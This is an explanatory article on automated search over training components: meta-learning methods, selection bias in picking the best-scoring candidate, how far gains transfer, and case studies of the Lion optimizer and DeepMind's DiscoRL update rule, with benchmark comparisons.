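# Automated search over AI training procedures and reward models: methods, results and whether the gains hold

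## How a search over training components works

Automated search over training procedures is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses some part of how a model learns. Normally a researcher fixes the training procedure, and the computer then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to fit a set of examples. Here a second program varies the procedure itself, trains a model with each version and keeps the versions whose models score best. *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to 1987, when J. Schmidhuber proposed networks that take in their own weights and predict changes to them. Researchers also call the field meta-learning or, now that language models write many of the candidates, algorithm discovery.

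A search over training components always returns a highest-scoring candidate. It takes separate work to find out whether that candidate is a better way to train or merely suits the score the search used.

### What a search can change

Most searches target the optimizer, the loss, the data, the reward or the whole training script. The optimizer is the rule for updating the model's parameters from gradients, which give the direction each parameter should move to reduce error. The loss is the formula for that error. A preference loss, for instance, trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a rater has marked one as preferred. Searches over data change the mixture, which is how much of the training material comes from each source, or the order in which it is used. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, a reward scores what the model does. The score may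 come from a reward function, which is a formula or program, or from a reward model, a second trained model that has usually learned to score from preference pairs. The training script is the widest target because its code includes all of these, along with the network's design and the schedule of the run.

The more training components a search can change, the less often it produces working code. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, divided training code from fourteen fields into modules such as loss, optimizer and network, and had language-model agents write some modules while the others stayed fixed. DeepSeek-v3.2, the most reliable of the three open-weight models they tried, produced a valid solution in 71.3% of attempts when it wrote one module and in 40.5% when it wrote all of them. For GPT-OSS 120B the rate fell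 from 59.5% to 17.8%. Both models date from 2025, and a current one would probably fail less often, but writing more modules will still leave more ways to fail.

### The two-level problem

Every search of this kind consists of two nested loops. The inner loop is one complete training run with a given candidate component. The outer loop proposes candidates, reads their scores and proposes the next ones. In symbols:

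$$c^{*}=\arg\max_{c\,\in\,C}\; S(\theta_c,\,D_{\text{val}}),\qquad \theta_c=\mathrm{Train}(c,\,D_{\text{train}},\,r)$$

Here $c$ is a candidate component and $C$ is the set of all candidates the search can express. $D_{\text{train}}$ is the training data, and the random seed $r$ fixes the starting parameters and the shuffling of the data. The training run produces the parameters $\theta_c$. The outer loop ranks candidates by the search objective $S$, computed on separate validation data $D_{\text{val}}$, and $c^{*}$ is the candidate with the highest score. If the component has to serve several tasks, $S$ is an average over them.

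Accounts of the problem from *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning* (2018) to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describe the inner loop as minimising a loss. Real runs stop well before they reach an exact minimum, so the choice of optimizer can change the final model, which it could not do if every run reached the same minimum. Much of what a search can find affects how far a run gets in a fixed number of steps. The definition of $S$ matters for the same reason. Hospedales and colleagues point out that a score taken at the end of training favours good final models, while a sum of scores taken after every step also favours fast learning.

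Searches are expensive because each value of $S$ requires a complete training run. They therefore tend to use a proxy task, a smaller run that stands in for the full one. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) did this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, in a demonstration on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. They scored candidate losses by training an image network for five epochs (passes over the data), then tried the best three in runs of 100 epochs.

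The search uses training data to fit the parameters and validation data to rank the candidates. It does not use held-out data to propose or choose anything, so the search does not bias results on those data. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used agents to improve image classifiers and other models. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 50,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 5,000 as held-out data, and the agents received feedback only from the validation images. An agent that makes many attempts against the same 5,000 images can end up with models that suit those particular images. The validation error then falls below the error on new images from the same source. Bertran and colleagues also prove bounds on this gap.

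A search for a general-purpose component needs to hold out whole tasks as well as single examples. In an example from Goldie and colleagues, an agent develops a loss function with feedback from the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10, then has to use it to train a classifier on another, CIFAR-100. Their software creates the final test code only after the search ends, so that no information about the test data can leak to the agent. They say earlier benchmarks mostly tested an algorithm on the same dataset the agent had used to develop it.

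### Four ways to propose candidates

The simplest outer loop draws candidates at random. It needs a range of choices and a way to score the outcome, and because no draw depends on another, all the runs can happen at once. But it is wasteful, because it doesn't use earlier results to choose later candidates, and in a large space of programs most draws would not train a model at all. Random sampling is still useful as a baseline, since a more sophisticated method should beat it with the same budget.

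Evolution uses earlier results to produce new candidates. It keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of them (mutation), sometimes mixes two (crossover), scores the offspring and carries the best into the next generation. If the candidates are programs, a mutation might replace one operation or constant in the code. If they are small neural networks, such as one that computes the optimizer's step, the search can add random noise to the network's weights, run the inner loop with each noisy copy and shift the weights towards the copies that scored well. Neither version requires derivatives, so the score can come from any procedure. Hospedales and colleagues add that a diverse population helps the search escape dead ends, but warn that the population has to grow rapidly with the number of parameters to be learned. Evolution can also require many training runs. Goldie, Wang and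 colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that the search behind an optimizer called Lion evaluated 30,000 programs for a single seed, even though it started from hand-made optimizers.

Meta-gradient methods use calculus instead of trial and error to improve the component $c$. The derivative of the score with respect to $c$ gives the direction in which a small change of $c$ would raise the score. By the chain rule, it is $dS/dc=(dS/d\theta)\,(d\theta/dc)$. The factor $d\theta/dc$ is hard to compute because the final parameters depend on $c$ through every update of the run. Software can compute it by breaking the run into elementary operations and chaining their derivatives, but the naive way stores all the intermediate results. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) puts the storage at terabytes even for MNIST, a toy dataset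 of handwritten digits. Its method stores on the order of $\log n$ training states for a run of $n$ steps and computes on the order of $n\log n$ steps. For a thousand steps that means, up to constant factors, ten stored states and ten times the work of ordinary training. Other researchers differentiate through only short stretches of the run, which saves memory but biases the result, as Goldie and colleagues observe in their 2025 comparison.

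A meta-gradient gives a direction of change for every adjustable number at once, however many there are. Everything between $c$ and the score has to be differentiable, so the method can tune the weights of a small network that serves as a loss but cannot swap one line of code for another.

A language model can propose new loss functions. In Lu and colleagues' loop, the prompt contains several established losses with their scores, and the language model replies with a short rationale, a name and a Python function. Unit tests check the function, including the shape of its output. If it fails, the language model receives the error message and tries again. If it passes, the inner loop trains a model with the new loss, and the score is added to the prompt for the next round. Lu and colleagues tried roughly 100 preference losses this way, far fewer than Lion's 30,000 candidates. Such a small search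 is possible because the language model was trained on much of the literature and seldom proposes nonsense.

A language model also needs an existing algorithm to start from. Goldie and colleagues, who compared several of these methods in reinforcement learning, had to leave the language model out for one update rule because they found no suitable starting algorithm in the literature. For an optimizer with many unusual inputs, the model's proposals failed badly even though it was told what each input meant. The model was o3-mini, released by OpenAI in 2025, and it is unclear how much better a stronger one would do. For a component that penalises large changes of behaviour during training, the language model's versions did worse than those of the other methods in the environments used for the search but best in new ones, apparently because they stayed close to the well-tried formula they started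 from. This comparison is less reliable because each method had only one search seed, and because the language model's candidates used settings tuned separately for each environment, including those meant for testing.

### Why the best score is too high

All four methods end by picking a maximum, and the maximum of noisy scores is biased upward, an error called selection bias. Suppose a search trains 100 equally good candidates, each of which would average 70% accuracy over many runs. The random seed shifts the score of any single run, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A few of the 100 scores will land near 68% and a few near 72%, and the search picks the highest. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives an approximation that, for normally distributed noise, puts the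 expected maximum of 100 draws 2.50 standard deviations above the mean. The search would therefore report about 72.5% accuracy for a candidate whose true average is 70%.

Retraining the winner with a new seed gives an expected score of 70% again. The new run also has a point of noise, so it may well score 69 or 71, but its score is not biased upward because it wasn't selected for being high. The selection bias grows slowly with the number of candidates. The same approximation gives a bias of about 1.5 points for ten candidates and 3.9 for ten thousand.

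Real candidates differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Hu and Tang (2026) calculate how much in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. If true quality varies among candidates with standard deviation $s$ and the noise has standard deviation $e$, the expected genuine share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. With both at 1 point, the top-scoring of 100 candidates appears about 3.5 points above average but is really about 1.8 points above it.

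In these experiments, language models rewrote their own instructions. Instructions are not a training component, but the loop also keeps a change only if it scores better. When the loop used 16 test questions to choose what to keep, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Much of the luck comes from which questions are chosen, so a rerun on the same 16 would leave most of it in place. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, but a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

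### How far a gain carries

A found component may go on helping under conditions other than those of the search, and the word for this is transfer. The conditions can be put in rough order of difficulty:

1. A new seed, with the same data, task and length of run.
2. New data from the same source, such as photographs that the search never used but that the same people collected in the same way.
3. A new task, for instance a different set of categories or a different game.
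4. Longer training, where an advantage in the first few minutes may fade or turn into a handicap.
5. A larger model, for which the best settings often differ and which costs too much to try often.
6. A different metric, one that measures what people want from the model by some means other than the search objective.

The order is a rule of thumb, and a component can pass a late step after failing an early one. For example, the losses that Lu and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 carried over to other network designs and to runs twenty times as long, but all of these tests used CIFAR-10.

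A gain that disappears somewhere along this list may have been noise, which new seeds and fresh data in the original setting are enough to reveal. It may also have been real but local. For example, a schedule of step sizes might do best in five-minute runs because it takes large steps early and then stops exploring. It would do best again with any seed and any fresh sample of the same data, but it would lose in a week-long run, so the problem appears only when someone changes the setting. Both cases are overfitting to the search objective, meaning improvement on the search objective that does not appear in held-out evaluation. Hospedales and colleagues describe the local kind as relatively common where a search had only a few tasks to learn from.

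Goldie and colleagues found a crude form of overfitting in their 2026 benchmark, where some agents hard-coded the dimensions of the search datasets and their code then failed on any other data. They also used Elo scores, as in chess, to rate the agents' algorithms against an unmodified standard implementation. Between the search datasets and the unseen ones, the standard implementation rose from 1129 to 1144, while DeepSeek-v3.2 fell from 1031 to 998 and Devstral2 from 948 to 928. But GPT-OSS 120B rose from 892 to 931, so the evidence for overfitting is mixed. A gain that holds only under the search conditions calls for a broader search, with more tasks or longer inner runs, whereas a gain that was only noise calls for more seeds and more validation data. A team that tries its best-scoring candidate on a larger model and sees no improvement can't tell which of these it needs unless it first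 reran that candidate at the original size.

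## Lion: an optimizer found by evolving programs

Lion is an optimizer found at Google by searching over short programs. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, reported that it usually matched or beat AdamW, the default optimizer for most large language models, and sometimes needed only a fraction of the compute. Other groups have since compared the two on language models, tuning both carefully, and found that Lion gave little or no speed-up and did worse relative to AdamW as the models grew.

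### An optimizer as a short program

Each candidate in the search is a function that runs once per training step. It receives the model's weights, their gradient and the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. It also receives two memory variables, which start at zero and carry information from one step to the next. It returns the amount to subtract from the weights and new values for the two memory variables. Its body is a list of assignments, each applying one of about 45 mathematical functions to variables or constants. The search could change only this function, whereas some later agents edit the optimizer along with the rest of the training script.

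AdamW takes nine such lines. Its first memory holds momentum, a running average of recent gradients, and its second holds a running average of squared gradients. The step is the first divided by the square root of the second, so a parameter whose gradients keep the same sign moves further than one whose gradients fluctuate. AdamW also applies weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero. Candidates get only two memories, so none can use more memory than AdamW.

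Good programs are rare in this space. Chen and colleagues sampled more than two million programs at random, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW on a test task that needed little compute. So they started evolution from AdamW, with a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle, the software draws two programs at random and replaces the oldest program with a mutated copy of the better one. A mutation inserts a random statement, deletes a statement or changes an argument. It can also multiply a constant by a random factor, so the search tunes settings while it changes the formula. To check whether the new formulas helped, Chen and colleagues ran a search that could change only AdamW's constants. Evolution scored better, although the constants-only search had four times the compute.

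Many mutations break a program or leave its result unchanged. Before any training, the software traces each new program to find the type and shape of every variable. If these are inconsistent, it mutates the parent again until it gets a valid child. It then computes a hash, a code that identifies how the outputs depend on the inputs. Programs that do the same calculation but are written differently share a hash, so the search can reuse the stored score. In five runs of 300,000 programs, about 89% of the programs matched an earlier one, which cut the computation needed roughly tenfold.

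The trace also shows which statements have no effect on the output. By the end, these made up about 70% of the code. The software skips these statements when it runs a program but leaves them in place for later mutations. Each mutation changes only one statement, so a large change has to pass through steps that have no effect yet.

### From small proxy tasks to large models

The proxy tasks took up to about 20 minutes each on a single TPU v2, one of Google's machine-learning chips. The image task trained a three-layer vision transformer on a tenth of ImageNet, and the search maximized validation accuracy. The text task trained a two-layer language model on LM1B, a billion-word collection, and the search minimized perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The whole search took about 3,000 chip-days. Training the models that Chen and colleagues wanted to improve could be more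 than 10,000 times as large a job, taking days on 512 newer chips.

"Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms" measured how well proxy scores carried over by testing programs from the search on a task about 500 times larger. Scores on both tasks improved at first, but later the proxy score kept improving while the score on the larger task got worse. The paper calls this overfitting to the search objective "meta-overfitting". It began after about 15% of the search in one run and about 90% in another. Half of 50 runs overfitted early, and the runs that overfitted later tended to produce better optimizers for the larger task. The program with the best proxy score at the end of a run can therefore do worse on the larger task than one found earlier in the same run.

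Chen and colleagues responded with a selection funnel. They tested programs with good proxy scores on a task ten times larger, and only those that beat the baseline there went on to one a hundred times larger. This saves compute because most candidates drop out before the larger tests. But scores on the larger tasks are also used to choose the winner, so the winner's scores on them have selection bias too.

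When the proxy task had less data, the search was also more likely to find optimizers with stronger regularisation, which makes a model less likely to memorise its training examples.

Chen and colleagues simplified the evolved program by hand to produce Lion. The program divided a quantity by the square root of its own square, which leaves only its sign, so they replaced those lines with a sign function. They removed two other lines after seeing no loss of quality. They also merged two running averages, with constants of about 0.9 and 1.1, into one with a constant of 0.99. The program's less rounded constants, 0.899 and 1.109, multiply to 0.997, which would give a noticeably longer memory, so the published default is partly a result of the manual simplification.

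### One step of Lion and AdamW

Lion (short for "EvoLved Sign Momentum") keeps one memory, the momentum $m$. For a parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$, it computes

$$c_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t$$
$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\theta_{t-1}\big)$$
$$m_t=\beta_2 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. By default $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.99$, so the current gradient makes up 10% of the blend $c_t$ but only 1% of the new momentum. Lion's updates can therefore respond to the latest gradient while still using a long history of earlier gradients.

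AdamW, apart from a correction that matters mainly early in training and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, computes

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$
$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\big(m_t/\sqrt{v_t}+\lambda\theta_{t-1}\big)$$

with defaults of 0.9 and 0.999. Take two parameters, both equal to 0.5 and both with a previous $v$ of 0.0016. The first has had fluctuating gradients, the second a steady gradient of 0.04. The learning rates and weight decays below are the ones Chen and colleagues used for image generation: 0.00003 and 0.1 for Lion, 0.0003 and 0.01 for AdamW. For simplicity both optimizers start with the same momentum.

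| | Fluctuating gradients | Steady gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum before the step | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Current gradient | −0.1 | 0.04 |
| Blend of the two (90% and 10%) | 0.008 | 0.04 |
| AdamW: blend divided by $\sqrt{v_t}$ | 0.199 | 1 |
| AdamW: amount subtracted | 0.000061 | 0.000302 |
| Lion: sign of the blend | 1 | 1 |
| Lion: amount subtracted | 0.0000315 | 0.0000315 |

AdamW moves the second parameter about five times as far as the first, while Lion moves both by the same amount. Because Lion doesn't shrink its step when a parameter's gradient is noisy, it needs a lower learning rate than AdamW. The learning rate multiplies the weight decay, so the weight decay has to be higher to compensate. Lion also has trouble with small batches, because noise in the gradient can flip the sign of the update and Lion still takes a full step in the wrong direction.

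Earlier hand-designed optimizers, such as signSGD (2018), also used sign-based updates, but with a different momentum rule. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) also found a sign-based update through evolutionary search, although that update kept some of Adam's adaptive terms. The search used training runs of only 500 steps, so its agreement with Lion may reflect what works in short runs.

### The gains reported in 2023

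Chen and colleagues tested Lion on models much larger than the proxies, and the table shows some of the results. ViT stands for vision transformer, and FID measures image quality (lower is better). The baseline is AdamW except in the last row, where it is Adafactor, a related optimizer that uses less memory.

| Model and size | Training data | Measure | Baseline | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 26M parameters | ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | 76.34 | 76.45 |
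| ViT-B/16, 87M | ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | 75.48 | 77.44 |
| ViT-B/16, 87M | ImageNet with strong augmentation | Accuracy (%) | 80.12 | 80.77 |
| ViT-L/16, 305M | JFT-300M, then ImageNet | Accuracy (%) | 87.72 | 88.50 |
| Image generator, 256 × 256 pixels | ImageNet | FID | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Language model, 7.5B | 300 billion tokens of mixed text | Average on three question-answering tasks | 24.1 | 24.7 |

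Lion's largest reductions were in compute. After pre-training on JFT-300M, Google's internal image collection, a vision transformer trained with Lion matched AdamW's accuracy on one version of the ImageNet labels with a fifth of the compute. The image generator needed 2.3 times fewer steps with Lion than with AdamW. On PG-19, a collection of books, Lion trained a language model of 336 million parameters 1.5 times as fast as AdamW and one of 731 million twice as fast. But the three largest language models, from 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters, had the same perplexity with either optimizer throughout training. Chen and colleagues consider perplexity more reliable than the task averages on which Lion scored higher.

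Lion's developers also reported that its advantage was very small on ResNets and shrank with strong augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images). Lion did about as well as AdamW on several tasks with massive, high-quality datasets, and they expected no benefit with batches under 64 examples. The search took a lot of computation and favoured optimizers similar to existing ones, and its results had to be simplified by hand.

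Batch size probably inflated some of Lion's image results. Chen and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers, but trained the ImageNet transformers in batches of 4,096. In their test on ViT-B/16, that was the best batch size for Lion, while AdamW did best at 256. Teams that have to use large batches would still benefit from Lion, but those free to choose the batch size might gain less than the table suggests.

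Lion uses less memory than AdamW because its formula requires storing one number per parameter instead of two. ViT-B/16 fitted on 8 chips with Lion but needed 16 with AdamW.

### What remains when AdamW is tuned equally

A poorly tuned baseline can make a rival optimizer look faster than it is. The survey *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of AdamW settings that need attention, including batch size and warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises from near zero. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested a training recipe that many optimizer papers had used as their baseline. Changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast for a model of 100 million parameters.

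They then compared eleven optimizers, including Lion, on language models. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. They ran the full procedure for six combinations of model size and training length, and for six more they retuned only the settings whose best values had shifted. The best values differed widely between optimizers. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6 and AdamW's about 0.1, so using one value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage.

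Wen and colleagues compared optimizers by how much training data they need to reach the same loss. They fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match another optimizer's final loss. If Lion reaches a loss with 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and AdamW would need only 9.5 billion, Lion's speed-up is 0.95. By this measure Lion was at most 5% slower than AdamW and sometimes slightly faster, far from the doubling on PG-19. The fastest optimizers in the comparison reached 1.4 times AdamW's speed. These optimizers treat the weights as matrices, and the Lion search could hardly have found them because it lacked the functions needed to build them.

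Lion fell further behind AdamW as models got larger. These results from the longest runs, which used about 160 tokens per parameter, show only small differences in final loss. Nesterov AdamW is a close variant of AdamW, and Muon is one of the matrix methods.

| Model size | Lion | Nesterov AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130M | 3.252 | 3.251 | 3.240 |
| 300M | 3.046 | 3.039 | 3.032 |
| 520M | 2.915 | 2.907 | 2.900 |

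As model size increases, Lion's gap to Nesterov AdamW grows here from 0.001 to 0.008, but in the shortest runs it shrinks from 0.021 to 0.008. Wen and colleagues did not train Lion at their largest size, 1.2 billion parameters. The alternatives they did train at that size were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, and the resulting models did no better on practical tests.

A second benchmark also found that Lion does worse at larger model sizes. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. At 124 million parameters, Lion benefited greatly from larger batches, and with batches of 262,000 tokens it did at least as well as AdamW, even in long runs. A longer warm-up also put it ahead. At 720 million parameters it fell behind, even with batches of about a million tokens, which should have favoured it. Wen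 and colleagues object that some learning rates in these larger runs were carried over from smaller models without enough retuning. That makes the exact ranking less certain, but both benchmarks found that Lion did worse as models grew.

Chen and colleagues had seen the opposite trend on PG-19, where the speed-up grew with model size. The training data may explain the difference. They trained on roughly 33 billion tokens from two fairly small collections, PG-19 and Wiki-40B, and left out their largest model on Wiki-40B because it overfitted badly. They suggest that the sign operation acts as regularisation, which would help most when a large model sees the same text repeatedly. The two benchmarks used much larger collections, and Lion's advantage in perplexity disappeared in Chen and colleagues' own experiments when they trained on 300 billion tokens.

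Newer tests show that Lion can be hard to tune. In *ZEMA* (2026), which proposes a rival optimizer, Lion diverged (its loss blew up) at the learning rate implied by its published guidance. The guidance recommends a rate 3 to 10 times lower than AdamW's, but the best rate in this test was 0.0001, which was 80 times lower than AdamW's. Chen and colleagues had also used 0.0001 for their 7.5-billion-parameter model, so their absolute rate carried over even though their recommended ratio did not. In *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), a comparison on small models, Lion diverged on two of three seeds after a planned change in the training schedule. These models were trained on LM1B, the same text that the original search had used as its language proxy, but they were of a different kind from the models in that search.

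There is less evidence on larger models. *OLion* (2026) compares AdamW and Lion on a 7-billion-parameter model, but it proposes a competing optimizer and ran both at default settings, so it provides little evidence about which is better when tuned. *PowerStep* (2026), also by developers of a competing optimizer, tried three learning rates for Lion on an 8-billion-parameter model. Lion's loss came close to AdamW's at the recommended low rate, but Lion became unstable at AdamW's own rate. This result doesn't suggest that Lion is much worse than AdamW at 8 billion parameters, but trying three learning rates is far less tuning than Wen and colleagues did at smaller sizes.

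## DiscoRL: a reinforcement-learning rule learned across many games

DiscoRL is a method for learning the rule by which reinforcement-learning agents improve, using the experience of many agents in many games. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper in *Nature*, introduced it. Its two searches used 57 and 103 games, and each produced a neural network that serves as the rule. The Lion search, by contrast, used two small proxy tasks and produced a few lines of readable code. DiscoRL's rules beat hand-designed ones on the Atari games used in the searches and did well on several games outside them. In small, short tests in 2026, the released rule had no consistent advantage over DQN, a standard algorithm from 2015.

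### What an update rule does

An agent has a policy, which gives a probability for each available action. An update rule turns the agent's experience into a change in its weights. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as a function

$$\Delta\theta_t=f(\theta_t,\xi_t,\mathcal{D}_t)$$

where $\theta_t$ are the policy's parameters, $\xi_t$ is whatever else the rule trains or remembers, and $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the experience so far. If the network design, optimizer and training loop stay fixed, each different $f$ is a different reinforcement-learning algorithm.

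In a hand-designed rule, researchers decide what the agent should predict and how to correct the predictions. DQN predicts the value of each action, meaning the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. Its target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Suppose the agent values an action at 5, receives a reward of 1 and then values its best next action at 6. With a discount of 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so the update raises the original estimate towards 6.94. Using one estimate to correct another is called bootstrapping. PPO, another standard rule, also penalises large changes to the policy.

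*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), by some of the same researchers, had already searched over both what an agent should predict and how it should learn from those predictions. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), was learned on simple tasks such as grid worlds. DiscoRL is a more flexible kind of rule, learned on much harder games.

### How DiscoRL learns its rule

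Each agent is a neural network that produces a policy $\pi$, action values $q$ and two sets of predictions, $y$ and $z$. The predictions in $y$ depend on what the agent observes, and those in $z$ also depend on the action. Neither $y$ nor $z$ has a predefined meaning, so the search can determine how they are used. The agent also makes an auxiliary prediction about its policy.

A second network, the meta-network, takes the place of the hand-written rule. Its input is a short stretch of play, with the agent's outputs, the rewards and a signal for the end of each episode. The meta-network processes this sequence backwards, so its output for one moment can depend on what happened afterwards. It returns targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$, and the agent changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to them. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026),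 a reader's summary of the *Nature* paper, gives the agent's loss in simplified form:

$$\mathcal{L}_\theta=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}+\sum_{x\in\{\pi,\,y,\,z\}}D(\hat x,x_\theta)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the policy and the two sets of predictions. $D$ measures how far the agent's output is from its target, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the loss for the action values and the auxiliary prediction. If an agent moves left with probability 50% and the meta-network sets a target of 70%, the update raises the probability part of the way to 70%. The same update also moves the other outputs towards their targets. Because a target can depend on the agent's later predictions, the meta-network can learn its own form of bootstrapping.

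The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first its targets teach the agents nothing useful. The outer loop improves those weights, $\eta$, with a meta-gradient:

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta)\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla_\eta\theta)(\nabla_\theta J(\theta))\big]$$

$J$ is the reward the agents earn. The first factor, the effect of the meta-network on the agent's weights, again takes the most computation. The software computes it by differentiating back through only a window of recent updates. All the agents share one meta-network, so its weights have to suit many games at once.

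This method lets the outer loop improve the rule before the agents finish training. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale version of the same search, reports that DiscoRL's agents trained for 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps before new ones replaced them. After the search ends, the meta-network's weights stay fixed, and new agents can use the network to learn other games from scratch.

Oh and colleagues examined what the agents had learned to predict. Some predictions carried information about upcoming large rewards and about how random the policy would later be. When they altered predictions of later moments, the current targets changed substantially, which suggests that the rule bootstraps.

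### Results inside and outside the search

The search for the first rule, Disco57, used the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. It trained 128 agents on 1,024 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips for 64 hours, according to the *Paper Notes* summary. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps per game, equal to three ordinary experiments on each game. For the second rule, Disco103, Oh and colleagues added ProcGen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional worlds. This search trained 206 agents on 2,048 cores for 60 hours. With two cores per chip, that is about 2,560 chip-days, close to the 3,000 that the Lion search used on an older chip.

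On the 57 Atari games, Disco57 achieved an interquartile mean score of 13.86, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This mean leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the scores. Disco57 scored higher than earlier published hand-designed rules and took less time to run than MuZero, a strong DeepMind algorithm that plans with a learned model of the game. But the search had used the same 57 games to improve the rule. The agents in the test were new, so the result shows that the rule works with new seeds, but not whether it works on new tasks.

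The results on other benchmarks are better evidence that the rule is general. These benchmarks include Crafter, a survival game; NetHack, a dungeon game; and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | In the search; 13.86 | In the search; about the same |
| ProcGen | Unseen; above published methods | In the search; higher than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30 | Unseen | In the search; higher than Disco57 |
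| Crafter | Unseen; competitive | Unseen; human level |
| NetHack | Unseen; third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition | Unseen; higher than Disco57 |
| Sokoban | Unseen | Unseen; close to MuZero |

Disco57 placed third on NetHack without the extra rewards or hand-made subtasks that can make the game easier to learn. Oh and colleagues also report that the rule still worked for agents with far more parameters and training data than those used in the search. This is much wider transfer than one would expect from a rule found by searching on a few similar tasks.

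Oh and colleagues conclude that a rule improves when it is learned from more games, and from more varied and complex ones. The comparison between Disco57 and Disco103 supports this, but only some of the results test transfer to new games. Disco103's higher scores on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising because the search that produced it used both. Its gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are more informative about transfer because neither rule's search used those games.

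The second search used almost twice as many core-hours as the first, or about the same number per game, so Disco103 came from more total experience as well as a wider variety of games. Oh and colleagues report that more experience improves the rule. A search with 57 games and the larger budget would help to separate the effect of experience from that of variety.

The rule's generality has other limits. Humans still designed the agent's architecture, the form of its loss and the search procedure. The strongest results are for games with a fixed list of actions, so it is unclear how well the rule would work for robots, which often must choose continuous quantities such as the force of a movement.

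### Small-scale tests in 2026

Google DeepMind released Disco103's weights, along with code for using the rule and searching for new ones. According to its documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the code will not be actively maintained. The release includes only one game, Catch, in which a paddle has to catch a falling ball. *disco-103*, a volunteer's PyTorch version published by Asystemoffields, has 754,778 parameters, and an agent trained with it catches 99% of the balls after 1,000 training steps. This confirms that the released rule can train an agent, but Catch is far too easy to test the claims about Atari.

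Gaspard reran the whole search using 225 million steps, compared with roughly 34 billion for Disco57's best rule, and replaced the human-made games with 16 random ones. In each game, a random neural network determined how 32 numbers changed after each of four possible actions. Half of the reward depended on whether the agent followed a random strategy, and the other half depended on the resulting numbers.

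On four random games that the search had not used, the resulting rule, GREMLIN, closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. It did better than the untrained rule on all six human-made games but never matched DQN. The table shows mean scores for five agents per game after four million steps; higher is better.

| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
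| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's difficulty with human-made games fits the claim that variety matters. All of its training games had four actions, lasted 128 steps and gave a reward at every step, while in Acrobot the agent has to build up momentum long before it reaches the goal. But Gaspard ran only one search, with less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, and says that too little training could also explain the difficulty.

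Disco103's own scores in this table are more surprising, because it beat DQN on only two games, and its lead on Seaquest is small compared with the differences between agents. It barely improved on the untrained rule on Breakout, even though that game, like Space Invaders, Qbert and Seaquest, was in the Atari set used in its search. However, Gaspard's agents were small networks that received the contents of the game's memory instead of images, and they trained for far fewer steps than the 200 million in the original evaluation. A rule that is excellent in long runs with large networks may therefore be a poor choice for short runs with small ones.

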